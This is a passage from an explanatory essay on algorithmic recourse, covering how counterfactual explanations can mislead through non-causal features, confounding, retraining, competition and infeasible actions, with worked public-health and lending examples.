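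Their main example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code is public. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. Either would produce the same correlation in the company's records, but applicants who contribute more in order to get hired would become more skilled only in the first case.

Miller and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. They consider a procedure that takes any dataset and the costs of changing each feature, then either designs a model that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Such a procedure would reveal the direction of any direct causal link between two variables, such as contributions and skill. Suppose skill is the outcome and the costs are set so that people can change only their contributions. If the procedure finds a model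 that encourages improvement, contributions must cause skill, and if it reports failure, skill must cause contributions. Repeating this for every link would give the direction of every arrow in the causal diagram. Observational data can't generally settle those directions, so a procedure that succeeds must get causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect.

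A model can use effects of the outcome and still encourage people to improve the outcome itself. Exam scores are an effect of knowledge, yet an exam encourages people to learn if studying is easier than cheating. Miller and colleagues give a formal example in which a model uses only a non-causal feature and still encourages improvement, because changing that feature together with a cause of the outcome is easier than changing it alone. People's choice of action determines whether the outcome improves, and that choice depends on how hard each action is as well as on the causal diagram.

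### When many people follow the advice

Advice that works for one person may stop working when many people follow it. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, study how recourse affects the share of decisions that a model gets wrong. They compare two extremes. In the compliant case, people who change their features acquire the same chances of the outcome as others with those features. In the defiant case, their chances don't change, as with cough drops.

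The paper proves that if the model was initially as accurate as possible, and the advice takes people exactly to a 50% cut-off, recourse increases errors in both cases. People move from a region where the model's predictions were fairly certain to one where they are about as uncertain as possible. In one example, half of all people would have a good outcome, and the best possible model gets about 12% of cases wrong. If everyone it refuses follows the advice and gets accepted, the error rate in the defiant case rises to 50%, because the model now accepts everyone and half of them have a bad outcome. In the compliant case, it rises to about 31%. About 25 percentage points come from the half of all people who moved to the cut-off, where the model is wrong about one in two of them, and the other 6 come from people it had accepted from the start.

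Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever it increases errors, which is mainly the institution's view. In the compliant case, the same figures imply that the share of people with a good outcome rises from 50% to 69%. Advice that aims for a higher chance of a good outcome can also avoid the extra errors. If everyone who moved reached a 95% chance, as ICR can require, the error rate would be about 9%, lower than without recourse.

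The team also tested recourse on real datasets. Nobody in the data had followed any advice, so the team used a second model to generate people's outcomes after a change, assuming the compliant case. On census data, errors increased for most combinations of model and recourse method. With the method of Wachter and colleagues, for example, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for a model that combines many decision trees. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that such exceptions may occur because the models weren't accurate enough for the theorem to apply.

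An institution that expects people to follow its advice can set a stricter threshold for acceptance in advance. Under the paper's assumptions, it can then accept exactly the people it would have accepted without recourse. The advice only wastes people's effort in the defiant case, while in the compliant case some borrowers have to reduce their risk of default to get a loan they would have got without recourse.

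Retraining can also make the advice stop working. In the infection example, suppose half of the coughing visitors take cough drops. Then 915 visitors arrive without a cough, and 60 of them (6.6%) have the infection. If the hospital retrains its model on these visitors and keeps its 5% cut-off, it will turn everyone away, including the 810 uninfected people who never had a cough.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They call advice performatively valid if, whenever the original model would accept someone who has followed it, the best possible retrained model would too. This must hold however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that, without hidden common causes, validity can fail only if the advice changes an effect of the outcome, as with cough drops, or if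 an effect of the outcome influences who gets advice or what the advice is.

The second can ruin even advice to act on a genuine cause. In the paper's example, half of all job applicants have a degree, and each applicant has a level of autonomy between 0 and 1 that the employer can't see. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified ones are. The model accepts groups in which at least half are qualified. It therefore accepts people with degrees, 55% of whom are qualified, and active people without degrees, all of whom are qualified.

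The model refuses only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and their autonomy is always 0.55 or less. If they all get degrees, only the 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. That is a far smaller share than among people who had a degree all along, because the model had used GitHub activity to pick out applicants with low autonomy. The model can't distinguish the new degree holders from the others, so once they make up a fifth of the training data, the retrained model refuses everyone with a degree.

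The paper also identifies conditions under which advice to act only on causes stays valid. One is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh before the person reapplies. The advice also stays valid for many common types of causal equation, including linear ones in which unobserved factors are added. In the experiments, retraining didn't reduce acceptance for people who followed ICR. For people who followed counterfactual explanations or minimal interventions, acceptance fell by nearly 80% in a setting based on college data. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to act on than causes, so a fall this large shouldn't be taken as typical.

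*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) shows that competition can make advice fail even if nobody retrains the model. Suppose a college has 20 places, and the 20 applicants it admits all score above 70. It tells 30 others to aim for 70, and they all get there. If everyone reapplies, the same 20 people get the places, and the other 30 have made the effort for nothing. Jabbari's method therefore accounts for how the cut-off will move when choosing whom to advise and what score they should aim for.

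Researchers disagree about who should be responsible for keeping advice valid. One approach is to recommend larger changes, so that people still qualify after the model is updated. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that this puts too much of the burden on individuals, and that developers can help by choosing their updated models carefully. Avasarala and colleagues look for a model that would stay the same if its developers retrained it on people who had responded to its advice. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model under certain conditions, including that people don't respond too strongly.

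### When acceptance is enough

A loan applicant might reply that they want the loan, and that the accuracy of the bank's model is not their problem. This is partly right, because some of the people a bank refuses would have repaid and have nothing to improve. For them, ICR could mean a lot of extra work when the only problem is in the model. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. Miller and colleagues add that what counts as gaming usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system.

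Applicants who can't repay may be worse off with the loan than without it. Acceptance is also less secure if their ability to repay hasn't improved. If a bank promises to honour advice that doesn't improve it, the bank commits itself to making wrong decisions. If the bank makes no promise, it may retrain its model before the applicant reapplies. Aiming only for acceptance therefore makes most sense for someone who would repay anyway and can reapply soon.

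This defence applies only when reversing the decision is worthwhile even if nothing else changes. A low-risk prediction doesn't help patients with heart disease if their arteries are as narrow as before, and it may harm them by delaying treatment. Public health is usually similar, because no one approves or refuses a country based on its predicted deaths. The extra errors that worry Fokkema and colleagues therefore matter much less here. The rise in good outcomes from 50% to 69% would matter a great deal, but it happens only in the compliant case, where changing the features changes people's actual chances.

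There are exceptions, such as when a government lifts restrictions in districts with a low predicted risk. A district could then get its restrictions lifted by testing fewer people, which would reduce recorded cases and so lower the predicted risk. Local businesses might welcome the decision, but infections would continue. A health ministry that judged the policy by the model's predictions would conclude that it had worked.

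## Confounding and what a model's response to a changed input measures

Advice to change a feature can fail even when the feature does cause the outcome, because a fitted model may get the size or even the direction of the effect wrong. This happens when the feature varies with something else that affects the outcome. Most of the methods described so far assume there are no hidden common causes. That is a strong assumption in public health, where a district's poverty affects both its services and its death rate.

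### Clinics and deprivation

Suppose a health ministry knows the clinic density, X, and the mortality, Y, of many districts, but nobody has recorded their deprivation, U. Each variable is a difference from the national average, and all the numbers are invented. Deprivation has a variance of 1, and deprived districts have fewer clinics:

X := −U + e

Here e stands for everything else that affects where clinics are. It also has a variance of 1, and it is independent of U. Mortality follows

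Y := 3U − 0.5X + noise

so one more unit of clinic density lowers mortality by 0.5 points, and one more unit of deprivation raises it by 3.

The ministry's analysts fit a straight line that predicts mortality from clinic density alone. The slope of such a line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with U is −1, so

Cov(X, Y) = 3 × (−1) − 0.5 × 2 = −4

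slope = −4 / 2 = −2.0

This is four times the real effect. The extra −1.5 comes from deprivation. A district with one more unit of clinic density is, on average, half a unit less deprived, and that alone lowers its mortality by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. In general, for linear equations with one confounder,

slope = effect of X + (effect of U) × Cov(U, X) / Var(X)

and a model that uses only X can estimate only the sum.

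Suppose a district wants to lower its mortality by 4 points. The counterfactual explanation correctly describes the model, which would have predicted this reduction if clinic density had been 2 units higher. But building the clinics doesn't make the district less deprived, so mortality falls by only 0.5 × 2 = 1 point.

Confounding can also reverse the sign of the slope. Suppose the ministry had sent more clinics to deprived districts, so that X := U + e. The effect of clinics on mortality is still −0.5 per unit, but the slope is now −0.5 + 3 × ½ = +1.0. To lower predicted mortality by 4 points, the search removes 4 units of clinic density, but closing those clinics would raise actual mortality by 2 points.

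| Where the clinics are | Real effect per unit | Slope in the model | Change that lowers the prediction by 4 | What happens to mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer in deprived districts | −0.5 | −2.0 | 2 units more | falls by 1 |
| More in deprived districts | −0.5 | +1.0 | 4 units fewer | rises by 2 |

A ministry that sends help where people need it most can therefore end up with data in which the help looks harmful.

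Data on more districts would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the slope would still be wrong. Recording deprivation would correct it, because a model fitted to both X and U has coefficients of −0.5 and 3, and changing X in that model gives the right answer. A rough measure of deprivation helps much less. If half the variation in the ministry's deprivation index is measurement error, the coefficient on clinics moves only from −2.0 to −1.5, which is still three times the real effect.

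Other ways of explaining a model have the same weakness. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, warn against assuming that tools such as SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction among the features, also identify what decision makers should change. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, examine Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, and conclude that importance scores based on data alone are unsuitable for finding relevant features.

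### Outreach and vaccination

An obvious response to confounding is to give the model every feature available, but this can cause the opposite error. Suppose vaccination outreach, X, raises vaccine coverage, M, and coverage lowers mortality:

M := 0.5X + noise

Y := −2M + noise

There are no confounders this time. One more unit of outreach raises coverage by 0.5, which lowers mortality by 1 point, so a model that uses outreach alone learns a slope of −1. A model that uses both features gives coverage a coefficient of −2 and outreach a coefficient of zero, because outreach adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the district's coverage.

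Changing outreach in this model never changes the prediction, so a search for the smallest change will never return it. The ministry might conclude that outreach doesn't work and cancel it. The search would return higher coverage instead, which does lower mortality. But a ministry can't set coverage directly, and outreach is one way to raise it.

As in the loan and rice paddy examples, the model doesn't include the effect of outreach on coverage, so its coefficient for outreach leaves out any effect that outreach has by changing coverage.

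Adding deprivation corrected the clinic model because deprivation affects the number of clinics, while adding coverage spoiled the outreach model because coverage is a result of outreach. Both added features are correlated with X and help predict mortality. Those correlations alone don't show the direction of causation, so the analyst has to know it from another source.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists have long had this problem with ordinary regression. In a typical medical paper, Table 1 describes the participants, and Table 2 often lists the adjusted associations of several variables with the outcome, all from one model. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, argue that readers tend to interpret these numbers the same way, although they can mean quite different things.

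Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. Age and smoking may affect both infection and stroke, so the researchers adjust for them:

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

If nothing else confounds these relationships, β₁ is the total effect of HIV. But β₂ is only the part of smoking's effect that doesn't pass through HIV, because the model holds HIV status fixed. Since age also affects smoking, β₃ leaves out any effect of age that passes through smoking or HIV.

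If an unrecorded factor affects both smoking and stroke, β₁ is still correct, because the factor is connected to HIV only through smoking, and the model adjusts for smoking. But β₂ now mixes the effect of smoking with that of the factor.

β₃ is also wrong, for a less obvious reason. Smoking is now a *collider*, a common effect of two other variables, in this case age and the unrecorded factor. These two may be unrelated in the population, but they become correlated among people who smoke the same amount. If people smoke more as they get older, for instance, a young heavy smoker probably has more of the unrecorded factor than an old one. The coefficient for age then includes part of that factor's effect. The researchers can't fix this by leaving smoking out, because they need it to estimate the effect of HIV.

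A search for counterfactual explanations repeats the Table 2 fallacy automatically. It changes each input while keeping the others fixed, but the analysts chose those other inputs to predict the outcome, not to isolate the effect of the one being changed. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to using regression for prognosis and for intervention, explains that estimating the effect of each exposure generally requires a separate model. A ministry that wanted the total effects of 20 features might therefore need 20 models.

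Westreich and Greenland recommend drawing a causal diagram first and using it to choose the variables for each model. In their example, if there were no unrecorded factor, researchers could estimate the total effect of smoking from a model without HIV, and the total effect of age from a model with age alone. Otherwise, researchers can report only the estimate for the main exposure, or state which coefficients are direct effects.

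Sources differ on whether the other coefficients are worth publishing. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, advises against publishing them because they have no substantive meaning for the causal effect. Westreich and Greenland see one possible use. A researcher who studies HIV and stroke without data on smoking may need smoking's direct effect to judge how much smoking could bias the results. Neither view supports treating the coefficients as a list of things to change. Yet the practice was still common in 2018, according to *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy* by Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues.

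### Missing records and missing features

A model can also mislead because of which cases are in its data. Suppose 50 of a country's 100 districts have a laboratory, and outbreaks occur in 20% of districts with a laboratory and 20% of those without. The national database covers every district with a laboratory, but covers other districts only if they have an outbreak. It contains 50 districts with a laboratory, 10 of which had an outbreak, and 10 districts without one, all of which did. In a model fitted to this database, adding a laboratory lowers a district's predicted risk of an outbreak from 100% to 20%, even though laboratories have no effect on the real risk. Inclusion in the database is a collider because it depends on both laboratories and outbreaks.

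Regularisation, which adds a penalty for large coefficients when fitting a model, is another source of error. It often improves predictions for new cases, but Del Giudice (2024) contrasts the machine learning methods that use such techniques with classical statistical procedures, which are designed to represent causal relationships correctly. If two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty can remove one of them from the model, and the one that remains need not be the cause. A feature's absence from an explanation is therefore poor evidence that changing it would have no effect. The penalty can also shrink a coefficient without removing it. If it shrinks a true effect of −1 to −0.5, the recommended change will be twice what is needed.

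### When a causal reading is allowed

In some conditions, a model's response to a changed input does equal the effect of an intervention. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, find these conditions through a coincidence between two formulas. One of them defines the partial dependence plot, a common way to visualise a model. To draw it, an analyst sets one feature to the same value x in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values of x:

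PD(x) = average over records i of f(x, cᵢ)

where cᵢ stands for the other features of record i. The other formula is Pearl's back-door adjustment, which gives the average result of an intervention:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over c of E[Y | X = x, C = c]

If the model correctly estimates the average outcome for people with given features, and C satisfies certain conditions, these are the same quantity.

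The plot is an average of individual curves, each of which shows how the prediction for one record changes as the feature changes. A counterfactual explanation that changes one feature marks the point where such a curve reaches the target. The same conditions therefore determine whether the explanation has a causal reading:

- C includes no effect of X. The outreach model broke this condition by including coverage.
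- C blocks every back-door path, meaning every route between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The clinic model left one open because it didn't include deprivation.
- The model is accurate at the new value x′ as well as at the old one, which is doubtful if x′ lies far from the data.

When all of these hold,

f(x′, c) = E[Y | X = x′, C = c] = E[Y | do(X = x′), C = c]

The first equality depends on the model's accuracy and the second on the two causal conditions. Even when both equalities hold, the result is an average for districts with the same other features, so it doesn't show what would have happened in any one of them.

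Blocking the back-door paths takes more than including everything that happened before X. Adding a common cause to the model blocks the path that runs through it, but adding a collider opens a path that was already blocked. Zhao and Hastie give an example in which one variable, X₄, does both. It is a common cause of X₁ and Y, so the model must include it. But it is also a collider on another path:

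X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y

Including X₄ opens this path, so the model must also include X₃ or X₅ to block it again.

The conditions also have to hold for every feature that the search might change. If one input affects another, changing only the first leaves the second fixed, so the change in the prediction generally won't reflect the first input's total effect. For all of a model's one-feature explanations to be read causally, then, generally none of its inputs can affect any other. Karimi and colleagues considered this condition unrealistic.

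Zhao and Hastie apply their conditions to data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. To estimate the effect of air pollution, they assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other predictors, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these predictors block all the back-door paths. With three kinds of model, the predicted price hardly changes as pollution rises, until pollution reaches a fairly high level and the price drops. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

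Houses further from the city's employment centres are more expensive on average, but the model's individual curves slope the other way, with higher predicted prices for areas very close to the centres than for otherwise similar areas. Both trends could be causal. Distance may raise prices overall because crime is lower further out, but lower them when crime and everything else stay the same. A counterfactual explanation gives only this second, direct effect, so it could mislead someone who wants to know the overall effect. Zhao and Hastie acknowledge that all their causal assumptions are subjective judgements.

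*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show a feature's direct effect on the model's output, with the other features kept at their original values. It proposes a different plot for total effects, which requires a structural causal model. Learning such a model from data again requires assuming no hidden confounding, as Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*.

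If a confounder is unrecorded, an analyst may still be able to calculate a range for the effect. Suppose half of all districts have a clinic, and mortality is low in 80% of the districts with a clinic and 30% of those without. If every district had a clinic, the share with low mortality would be at least 40%, because 40% of districts already have both a clinic and low mortality. It would be at most 90%, because 10% of districts have high mortality despite having a clinic. This range holds however strong the confounding is, as long as one district's clinic doesn't affect another district. But among the districts without a clinic, which are the ones that might want the advice, the share that would have low mortality with one could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

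*Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (2021) develops methods of this kind for recommending actions. They work only if every recorded variable is discrete, with separate values such as yes and no. The range gets narrower if experts know which variables share hidden causes, but it is then harder to calculate.

### Why accuracy doesn't test the causal conditions

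Analysts usually judge a model by its predictions on held-out records. These come from the same system as the data used for fitting, so they contain the same confounding, and the model that predicts them best can have the wrong effect. In the original clinic example, the confounded slope of −2.0 has a mean squared error of 4.5 on new districts, while the true effect of −0.5 has an error of 9. Both figures leave out the noise in mortality, which adds the same amount to each.

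Accuracy is an even worse guide to the true effect of clinics when the allocation is reversed. The slope of +1.0 again has an error of 4.5 and the true effect an error of 9. Predicting the national average for every district has an error of only 6.5, so using the true effect is less accurate than using no model at all.

No other test on the same two variables would help either. Imagine a second country with no confounding, where clinics really do lower mortality by 2 points per unit:

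Y := −2X + noise

If every variable follows a bell curve and the noise is large enough, the two countries' data follow exactly the same pattern, so the same model is equally accurate in both. But adding 2 units of clinic density lowers mortality by 4 points in the second country and by only 1 in the first.

Accuracy bears on the third condition only for values that occur in the data, and even there, similar models can disagree. When Zhao and Hastie analysed the fuel economy of 398 car models, acceleration was strongly correlated with miles per gallon. Its apparent effect was small once the other features were taken into account, and three machine learning methods disagreed about the trend. They conclude that plots of a model's response to a feature can suggest causal hypotheses but shouldn't replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

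### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known example of an accurate model with a dangerous pattern. The example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

Neural networks predicted deaths from pneumonia most accurately. On one dataset, they had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.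 Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

The low predicted risk was correct as long as hospitals kept treating these patients the same way. But the project's aim was to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. Intensive care was a mediator between asthma and survival, so if a hospital had sent asthma patients home because their predicted risk was low, it would have taken away the care that made the risk low.

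The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to correct this, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight for asthma and set it to zero or make it positive.

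Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to data on 14,199 patients from the project. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

The model also predicted a lower risk for patients who hadn't had their blood urea nitrogen measured, probably because doctors don't usually order this test for people who look healthy. So a counterfactual explanation for a tested patient could be that the predicted risk would have been lower without the test. The confounder is how ill the patient looked, since it affects both the doctor's decision to order the test and the chance of death.

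Much larger datasets have the same problem. Caruana and colleagues fitted another model to 195,901 hospital patients, with 3,956 features each, to predict who would return within 30 days. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and large doses of the antibiotic amoxicillin were among the features that raised it most. Caruana and colleagues suggest the patient had an infection that wasn't responding to treatment. A smaller dose would lower the predicted risk, but it could make the infection worse. They state that "the model is not causal" and leave experts to work out the reasons behind its predictions.

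In a later talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs correcting before doctors use it for treatment decisions. The asthma pattern helps an insurer predict more accurately how patients will fare under the care they already get. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen under different care. The data contained little evidence about that for asthma patients, since most had gone straight to intensive care, so the correction had to come from medical knowledge.

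## Whether the suggested change can be made

A suggested change can be impossible to make even if the model has every causal effect right. We need to know whether the feature can change at all, whether this particular person or agency can change it and how, and how much that would cost and how long it would take. A suggestion can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a country can't change its latitude, and although its median age does change, no health ministry can lower it before the next epidemic. The ministry can build a hospital, but perhaps not by next winter.

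### Who can change what

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* sorts features into three groups. A person's birthplace is immutable. A credit score is changeable but not actionable, because people can't set it directly, although it will rise if they pay their debts regularly. A bank balance is actionable, because the account holder can deposit money.

Immutability is a property of the feature, but actionability depends on who is acting, so calling a feature "actionable" means little without naming the person or body that would act. For example, a ministry can change the number of hospital beds in a district, but a resident can't. Only the resident can give up smoking, though the ministry can raise the tax on cigarettes.

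Many features can change only in one direction, as age does, or only under certain conditions. In the survey's examples, a person on a temporary visa can't apply for credit, and a patient can have heart surgery only after drugs have brought their blood pressure under control. A list of changed features doesn't show that the drugs have to come before the surgery.

### Writing the limits into the search

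Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned such limits into constraints. They look for the easiest change that flips the prediction, but only within a set A(x) of changes permitted for a person with features x:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where +1 is the favourable decision. If a feature is immutable, the only permitted change to it is zero. Some features are immutable only for some people: a person without a doctorate can get one, but a person with a doctorate can't lose it. The number of credit cards can go from 5 to 3, but not to 0.5. Users can also add rules that link features, such as allowing at most one change within a group.

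The method works for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. It gives each actionable feature a grid of allowed values and uses an integer-programming solver, software that finds the best combination of discrete choices. The solver either returns the easiest permitted change that would alter the prediction or proves that none exists. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed can miss such a change, so it can't prove that none exists.

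Suppose a lender approves only people who have a job and a savings account and have never defaulted. The lender will refuse someone who defaulted ten years ago, even if they find a job and open an account. Ustun and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that a model can be as accurate as possible and still leave some people with no way to change its decision.

They found the same problem when they audited models fitted to the credit records of 30,000 people. Some of the models left part of the population with no permitted change that would alter the prediction, because of a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records whether the person has defaulted *recently*, which can change over time.

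The solver can suggest impossible or harmful changes if its constraints allow them. With another credit dataset, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature as actionable except age and number of dependants. For one 28-year-old, the listed changes included reducing the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, and increasing the number made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. Both changes satisfied the constraints, but nobody can undo a late payment, and paying even later is bad advice.

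### When no permitted change works

Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, call a prediction fixed if no permitted action leads to the favourable output. In logistic regressions they fitted to three datasets, the share of cases with fixed predictions was 7.4% for one set of consumer credit records, 22.2% for a set of home-equity credit records, and 55.3% for a dataset for detecting automated Twitter accounts. Fixed predictions can be useful in bot detection, since a malicious account shouldn't be able to escape detection by changing superficial details, but they can be disastrous in medicine. Lawless and colleagues cite a British model for allocating donor livers that excluded all young patients, however ill they were.

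Checking the people in a dataset one by one can miss such cases, because the next applicant may differ from all of them. Lawless and colleagues therefore check whole groups, such as everyone of a given age and gender. Their method, ReVer, looks for a contradiction that covers the entire group. Suppose a lender requires 12 points, people who have ever defaulted get at most 1 point for their credit record, savings earn at most 10 points, and nothing else counts. Adding the two limits gives at most 11 points, which contradicts the requirement of 12, so the lender will refuse everyone in this group, including people outside the dataset. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear limits has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction like this one.

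The team divided the home-equity data into 155 groups by characteristics that people cannot change. Case-by-case checks found that everyone in the training data could change their prediction in 91.6% of the groups. ReVer showed that every possible applicant could do so in only 54.2%. However, it counted nearly any combination of values within the range of the data as a possible applicant, so some of the people missed by the case-by-case checks may never exist.

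ReVer needs only the model and a description of the population, so outsiders can use it when the data are private. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a Pennsylvania sentencing tool that predicts reoffending from 37 features and classes anyone with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. They kept age and gender fixed but let every other feature change, including criminal history. People can't erase past convictions, but allowing this makes the result stronger. The method found two groups, defined only by age and gender, whose members the tool would not class as low-risk even with the best possible record. The result doesn't tell members of these groups what to change, but it gives them grounds to contest the tool.

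An outcome can sometimes be changed even when the model's prediction can't. If a model predicts a country's mortality from its latitude, median age and past death rate, no policy will change this year's prediction. A vaccination campaign could still save lives, but the prediction wouldn't reflect that because vaccination isn't one of the model's inputs.

### One result, several actions

Even when a feature can change, somebody has to choose how to change it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that a person can increase their income by finding a new job, getting a raise or working more hours. If the lender's model also uses length of employment, a new job resets that feature and may lead to a rejection, while waiting for a raise improves both income and length of employment. An applicant who sees only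 "increase your income" may not know that length of employment matters. Ustun and colleagues suggest telling people which other features they must leave unchanged.

In public health, the effect of a change can depend on how it is made. A country could lower the prevalence of obesity through diet programmes, exercise, drugs or surgery. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined until someone specifies how people's weight would change. Exercise may protect the heart even in people who lose no weight, surgery has its own risks, and smoking can lower weight while shortening lives.

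Suppose that three programmes would each reduce the prevalence of obesity in a country from 30% to 25%, with these invented effects:

| Programme | Obesity afterwards | Deaths prevented per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 25% | 15 |
| Drugs | 25% | 9 |
| Surgery | 25% | 7 |

A model that has obesity prevalence as an input, but not the programme, makes the same prediction in all three cases. In causal notation, average mortality under do(exercise programme) differs from average mortality under do(surgery programme), although both set prevalence to 25%. So do(prevalence = 25%) does not define a single average mortality, as it would only if every way of reaching 25% led to the same mortality. "Lower obesity" therefore violates the usual assumption that a treatment means the same thing for everyone.

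The number the model gives comes from comparing countries that differ in many ways besides obesity, and it may not match the effect of any programme a ministry could run.

### Starting from a list of actions

Naggita, Walter and Blum (2025), in *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*, search over concrete actions instead of feature changes. Each action j on their list has a known cost and a known effect vⱼ on the features. The search picks the cheapest set that gives the favourable prediction:

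minimise Σ costⱼ · aⱼ subject to f(x + Σ ± aⱼ · vⱼ) = +1

Here aⱼ is 1 if the person takes action j and 0 if they don't, and the sign allows for either adding or removing something.

In one test, a model used data from a US health survey to predict whether people had a healthy waist-to-hip ratio, based on their nutrient intake and a few demographic features. The actions were adding or removing any of 3,901 foods, and the cost was either their price or their calories. A search over features gives the person targets for calcium, iron, fibre and so on, and leaves them to work out a diet. The search over actions names the foods. On average, the two compared as follows:

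| | Feature changes | Concrete actions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to take | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Features changed | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| People who shared the same best advice | 1.0 | 27.5 |

The difference in the number of steps is partly due to Naggita and colleagues counting every feature change as a separate step, although one food can raise several nutrients at once. But giving the same advice to many residents is a real advantage for a public agency, which can't run a different programme for each of them.

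The team also trained neural networks to produce the advice directly from a person's features, using examples of people and their least demanding effective actions. When each piece of advice in the data suited more than 40 people, the networks gave exactly the right advice to 92% to 99% of new people. Rare advice was harder to get right, and on data from another health survey, accuracy fell from 98% to 70% when the team included advice that suited only a few people.

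Naggita and colleagues suggest that organisations could train a network on records of past interventions, because a trained network needs no access to the prediction model or information about the actions' effects. However, their own training examples came from an optimiser that was given those effects. Historical records show what people did, but not whether it was the least demanding action that would have worked.

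Nutrition tables give the effect of canned tuna on iron intake, but not on waist size. For waist size, the search relies on a predictive model, which is subject to confounding. Naggita and colleagues report almost three times as much "improvement" from concrete actions as from feature changes, but they define improvement as the distance between a person's old and new features. They did not measure anyone's health, and they warn readers not to use the results for self-treatment.

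### Effort has no common scale

To choose the easiest change, a search has to compare a year on the job with an amount of money. Most methods base this comparison on how much each feature varies in the data. Barocas and colleagues show that this comparison can be arbitrary. An extra year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of extra income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Suppose both lenders would approve the same applicant with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender would count the extra income as 1.6 years and advise the applicant to wait. The second would count it as 0.8 years and advise the same applicant to earn more.

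Ustun and colleagues instead measure changes in percentiles. To audit a model, they define the cost of a change as the largest shift a person must make in any one feature, so a cost of 0.20 means moving at least one feature by 20 percentiles. By default, a one-percentile change in income counts as being as hard as a one-percentile change in debt, though an expert can adjust the weights.

Such a measure is more useful for comparing models than for advising people. Ustun and colleagues trained two credit models, one without any data on people under 35, and set both to approve the same share of applicants. To be approved, the typical young adult whom the model refused had to move some feature by 14 percentiles under the model trained with that data, but by 66 under the model trained without it. A gap that large suggests a real disadvantage for young people, even if nobody knows how hard it is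 to move a feature by one percentile.

The effort a change takes also depends on its direction and on the person making it. The survey of recourse notes that spending $500 is easier than saving it, while an ordinary distance measure treats the two as equal. Someone with a sick parent may be unable to take a second job that a colleague would find easy. People also have other goals. Barocas and colleagues describe a worker who wants to change jobs for better health insurance, and who would be foolish to stay just to increase their length of employment. A higher income, by contrast, has benefits far beyond the loan. To tailor its advice, a lender would have to collect information about applicants' health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy.

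Constraints and costs don't guarantee that a suggested change can be made, though developers sometimes present them as if they did. *An integrated explainable AI framework with counterfactual optimization for decision support* (Jahan, Maua and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises managers on how to keep staff and customers. The paper states that the system's feasibility constraints and costs ensure that the recommended actions remain "realistic and implementable". But constraints exclude only the changes that somebody thought to exclude, and a low cost in a formula doesn't show that a manager has the budget or authority to act.

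### Inputs unlike anything in the data

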